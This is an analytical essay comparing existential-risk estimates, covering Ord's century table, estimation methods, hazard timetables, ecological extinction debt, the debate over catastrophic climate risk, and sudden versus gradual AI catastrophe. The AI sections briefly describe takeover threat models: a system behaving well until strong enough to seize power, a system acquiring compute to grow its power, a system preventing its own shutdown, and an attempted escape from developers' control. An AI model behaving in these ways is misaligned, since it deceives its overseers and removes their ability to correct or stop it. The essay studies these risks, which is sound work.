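Surveys and step-by-step models usually cover one danger at a time, but governments and donors have to choose between dangers. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains a widely quoted table that compares dangers by their estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Aird (2020) includes most of the table's entries in a database of such estimates and discusses others in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

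| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

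"Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord started from the view, common among AI experts, that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI therefore implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if machines reach that level. Ord put the risk from climate change far lower because even extreme warming would probably leave parts of the world habitable.

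The entry for climate change covers only the catastrophes it would cause directly. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord guessed that removing climate change from the next century would lower total existential risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, partly because international tensions would ease. At the top of that range, climate change contributes ten times the risk given in its entry, but a tenth as much as AI.

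Ord warns that his estimates indicate only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the estimate for AI were three times too high and the one for climate change three times too low, AI would still be the larger risk, at 3.3% compared with 0.3%. Aird suspects that the true uncertainty is larger. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, both risks could be 1%. In a reply to Ord that is also in the database, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, half of Ord's figure for climate change, but he considered only one route to catastrophe.

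### Estimates made by different methods

Estimates for different risks also rest on different kinds of evidence. A review by Beard and colleagues found that researchers usually estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes by counting past events or modelling physical processes. For climate change, some adapt models that climate scientists built for other purposes. Every source in the review that discussed AI relied at least partly on opinion, compared with 45% of all the sources.

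| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | Volcanic eruptions | Low | Low |
| Adapting an established model, if done well | Climate change | High | High |
| Averaging expert opinions | AI | Medium | Low |
| One person's judgement | Total extinction risk | Low to medium | Very low |

The high ratings for adapted models need serious qualification because most climate models aren't designed to assess catastrophes. The worst outcomes appear as outliers, and researchers disagree about whether to treat them as warnings or as failures of the model. Ord's estimates are all his own judgement, but he could draw on craters and telescope surveys for asteroids, while for AI he relied mainly on other people's judgements.

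Some published probabilities were not meant for such comparisons. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change used a probability of human extinction to decide how much weight to give to future costs and benefits. Aird left this figure out of the database because Stern hadn't intended it as an estimate. Rowe and Beard warn that people easily misuse numbers by applying them to purposes they weren't produced for, and add that ranking dangers requires less accuracy than predicting them. Ord's table is therefore better suited to deciding which dangers deserve attention than to calculating what a particular safety measure is worth.

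### The same risk on three timetables

Two accurate estimates of 10% per century can describe very different dangers. The chance of surviving the century is exp(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the hazard rates for all 100 years. For a 10% risk, *H* is about 0.105, but that total can be spread across the years in any way.

| Timetable | Hazard rate | Risk in first decade | Risk in last decade |
|---|---|---|---|
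| Constant | 0.105% per year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Confined to the first five years | 2.1% per year, then zero | 10% | 0% |
| Rising steadily from zero | Reaches 0.21% per year | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The formulas for zero events, including the one that gave about 1.2% per year for a nuclear exchange, assume a constant rate. A short period of risk might suit a technology that is dangerous only until reliable safeguards are discovered, and a rising rate might suit environmental damage that builds up.

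If the danger is confined to five years, surviving them reduces the remaining risk from 10% to zero. Under the rising rate, ten years without a catastrophe reduce the risk for the rest of the century only from 10% to 9.9%. An analyst who measured the first decade's risk perfectly and assumed it would stay the same would predict a 1% risk for the century, a tenth of the true figure.

Years without a catastrophe can also help to show whether a danger was ever real. Suppose an analyst thinks a technology is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all the danger falls within a five-year window, five quiet years reduce the probability that the technology is dangerous from 50% to 9%. If the danger instead rises steadily over a century, the first ten quiet years reduce that probability only to 49%. If the suspected risk is 10% rather than 90%, even a quiet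 five-year window lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%.

This reasoning works only if the analyst knows that the window has opened. If the analyst thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the quiet years fell inside it, the probability of the 90% theory falls to 45% instead of 9%. Years without a catastrophe from weak AI systems are therefore little evidence about the danger from much stronger ones.

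The timing of a danger also affects which precautions are useful. A safety programme that takes ten years to take effect would be useless against a danger confined to the next five years. Against the steadily rising danger, it would take effect with 99% of the hazard still to come.

### Extinction debt

Slow dangers can do much of their damage before anyone can count it. When people destroy part of a habitat, some species survive in numbers too small to last. Ecologists call these species an extinction debt.

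Cooke, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change*, estimated this extinction debt for 1,002 native plant species. They first modelled how much suitable habitat the plants had lost to changes in climate and land use. They then used the species-area relationship, the rule that larger areas support more species, to convert that loss into the number of species expected to die out. The rule usually takes the number of species to be proportional to the area raised to some power *z*. With a textbook value of *z* = 0.25, halving the habitat leaves 0.5^0.25, or 84%, of the species, so 16% would eventually disappear.

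By this method, 115 of the 1,002 plants were already heading for extinction in Britain, though some may survive elsewhere. Britain has lost 54 plant species since 1500, so counting only recorded losses would miss about two-thirds of the damage. By 2070 the number heading for extinction grows to 134 with low emissions and a more sustainable society, and to 196 in the worst scenario.

The figure of 115 comes from a model that doesn't predict when each species will disappear. The extinctions can take anything from years to centuries, and some species may adapt or benefit from conservation in the meantime. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) found that the time until half of the eventual extinctions have occurred is longer in larger areas. If that half-life were 50 years and the debt shrank at a constant proportional rate, a survey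 ten years after the damage would find only 13 of every 100 eventual extinctions. With a half-life of 200 years, it would find three.

The delay also depends on how long individuals live. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* found signs of an extinction debt among long-lived plants in 147 fragments of European grassland. The diversity of these plants matched the past landscape better than the present one. Short-lived butterflies showed no such debt after about 40 years.

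Projections for mammals and birds show that past extinctions can be a misleading guide to future ones. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* projects 30 mammal extinctions by 2100 if current rates continue, but 558 if the calculation includes each species' current threat level. Only part of that gap is extinction debt, because the threat categories also reflect dangers that people could still remove. For birds, *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes to conserve global bird diversity* (Stewart, Venditti and colleagues, 2025) estimates the debt separately. It projects 517 extinctions over the next century, of which about 254 would happen even if every current and future threat stopped at once. Recorded extinctions can therefore fall, as Wiens and Saban found for plant and animal genera, while the number of doomed species grows.

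### Warning, feedback and reversibility

A slow danger usually gives more warning than a sudden one. Scientists can measure warming every year, whereas an AI system planning to seize power might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. But warning helps only if it comes before the point of no return. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a model in which about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The ice would take a long time to melt, and returning to today's temperatures would not bring it back. This resembles an extinction debt, because the loss becomes unavoidable long before it happens.

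People also have more time to respond to slow risks. Falling prices for renewable energy and new climate policies have made the highest emissions scenarios less likely. Some feedbacks instead make climate change worse, as when thawing Arctic soil releases methane and carbon dioxide. In a sudden AI takeover, the harmful feedback could be faster than any response, because a system that acquired more computing power could use it to acquire still more.

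Slow dangers aren't necessarily milder or easier to undo than sudden ones. By recent estimates, the Permian extinction took tens of thousands of years, and it killed a larger share of species than the asteroid that struck at the end of the Cretaceous. Conversely, a company can shut down a dangerous AI system within hours if it notices the problem in time and the system can't prevent the shutdown.

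### Whether researchers neglect the worst climate outcomes

Ord's low figure for climate change would be less reliable if few researchers had studied how warming could cause a global catastrophe, and Kemp and colleagues argue that few have. They cite a text analysis which found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, cover warming of at least 3°C less than its likelihood warrants. They attribute this partly to international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly to scientists' fear of seeming alarmist.

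"Climate Endgame" gives four reasons for concern about climate change. It contributed to earlier mass extinctions and to the collapse of some past societies. It could set off other disasters, such as wars. It could cause several systems to fail together, and it could leave people unable to recover from an unrelated catastrophe. The danger to food supply might grow quickly as temperatures rise. In one study of the four main maize-producing regions, the annual chance of losing more than 10% of production rose from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C.

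In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) reply that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme scenarios. The two highest-emission scenarios, which they consider implausible, account for about half of the scenario mentions in the impacts sections of recent IPCC reports. Kemp and colleagues project that about two billion people could live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today. Burgess and colleagues object that this projection assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. For a more plausible high-emission path, they cite warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 and economic damage of about 2 to 15% of world output.

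In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues distinguish high emissions from catastrophe, which could also come from an unexpectedly sensitive climate, severe impacts, fragile societies or a bad response. They calculate that if each of these five layers, including emissions, had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%).

The first point is sound, but the calculation treats the layers as five separate routes to disaster. If a catastrophe required all five to go wrong, and they were independent, its probability would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Neither extreme is realistic, because high emissions alone don't kill a quarter of humanity, the threshold Kemp and colleagues use for a global catastrophe, but they do make severe impacts more likely, and severe impacts strain societies. The 99% is also only illustrative,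 and 99.9% would reduce the answer to 0.5%. The example shows that moderate warming could still be dangerous, but it doesn't support 5% as an estimate.

Other critics worry about the effect on the public. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) support the research in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, but warn that it could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage action. This is a reason to communicate the results carefully, but it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

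Later assessments have been somewhat more optimistic about extreme warming. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord (2024) argues that the risk from climate change has fallen because of progress on emissions and better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that the most extreme scenarios look less likely given this knowledge, but notes that feedbacks and tipping points remain uncertain. A reader commenting on the online version of *The Precipice Revisited* adds that the IPCC now expects severe impacts at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, which could offset some of the benefit. The existential risk from climate change may therefore have fallen much less than the chance of extreme warming.

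### Whether an AI catastrophe would be sudden

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and most people discussing AI risk have imagined a sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

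Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligent machine. Automation has destroyed many jobs, fake media have eroded trust, and surveillance has weakened democracy. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, and governments can't coordinate a response as regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

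The accumulative hypothesis combines a slow build-up with a sudden end, so the risk rises over time. Suppose a major shock occurs about once every 50 years, and the chance that it causes permanent collapse rises steadily from zero to 10% over a century. The total risk over the century is then about 10%, distributed over time in almost the same way as the steadily rising risk above. Surviving a shock early in the century would be little evidence that we would survive the same shock later.

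Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most of the disrupted systems recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

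Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no triggering shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. People exert influence deliberately as voters and consumers, but they also have influence because companies need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of national income in the United States for more than a century.

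If AI could do nearly all human work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept relying on people would fall behind their competitors. People would then lose their wages and much of the influence they have because they can strike, refuse orders and pay taxes. Fixing one system could weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to support displaced workers, those workers would depend on a state that no longer needed their labor or taxes. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

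Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need less tax from their citizens. The comparison supports the claim that governments may listen less to people they don't need. It doesn't show that this outcome is inevitable, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. It may also understate the danger, because even an oil-funded dictator needs human soldiers and police.

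Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could similarly cause upheaval before the technology does. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden breaks instead of a smooth decline.

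This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of steady decline, but Jedlička overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, for example because AI-assisted police could prevent protests. It remains unclear whether people would resist while they still had enough power to succeed, for example by striking before employers could replace them.

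It is unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes gradual routes. The book mentions "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", but its discussion of unaligned AI focuses on systems seizing control. Aird points out that the estimate could cover every kind of AI catastrophe or only some. If it covered only sudden takeovers, and gradual ones added an independent risk of 5%, the total would be 14.5%.

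### Reference classes for sudden and gradual versions

To estimate the risk of a sudden AI takeover, forecasters need cases in which a new and more capable competitor arrived before others could adapt, such as the extinction of large animals after humans reached Australia and the Americas. Near misses, such as an AI system trying and failing to escape its developers' control, would also be useful. Forecasters would also need to judge when AI systems became capable of a takeover, because years without one before then are almost no evidence of safety.

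The closest comparisons for the accumulative version are failures that spread through connected systems, such as blackouts, financial crises and the collapse of past societies. The useful base rate is how often a shock becomes a lasting collapse, so estimating it requires counting the shocks that societies absorbed too. Historians write more about the fall of empires than about crises that did not lead to collapse, so a list of famous collapses would make the rate look too high.

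Gradual disempowerment has no obvious event to count. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes it as a process involving many AI systems, in which workers lose their jobs until they can't afford basic needs. A list of sudden disasters would miss it. Steinhardt's, for instance, includes only events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, so it would omit a decline that killed 5% evenly over a century. Better comparisons are cases in which groups lost their economic importance, including rentier states that stayed democratic and workers who successfully resisted new technology.

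Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, through measures such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. These measures could reveal a problem before any catastrophe had happened, much as habitat loss can reveal an extinction debt. Ecologists can check their estimates against places where species have already died out. But no society has yet gone through the change that these measures are meant to detect, so nobody knows at what level it would be too late.
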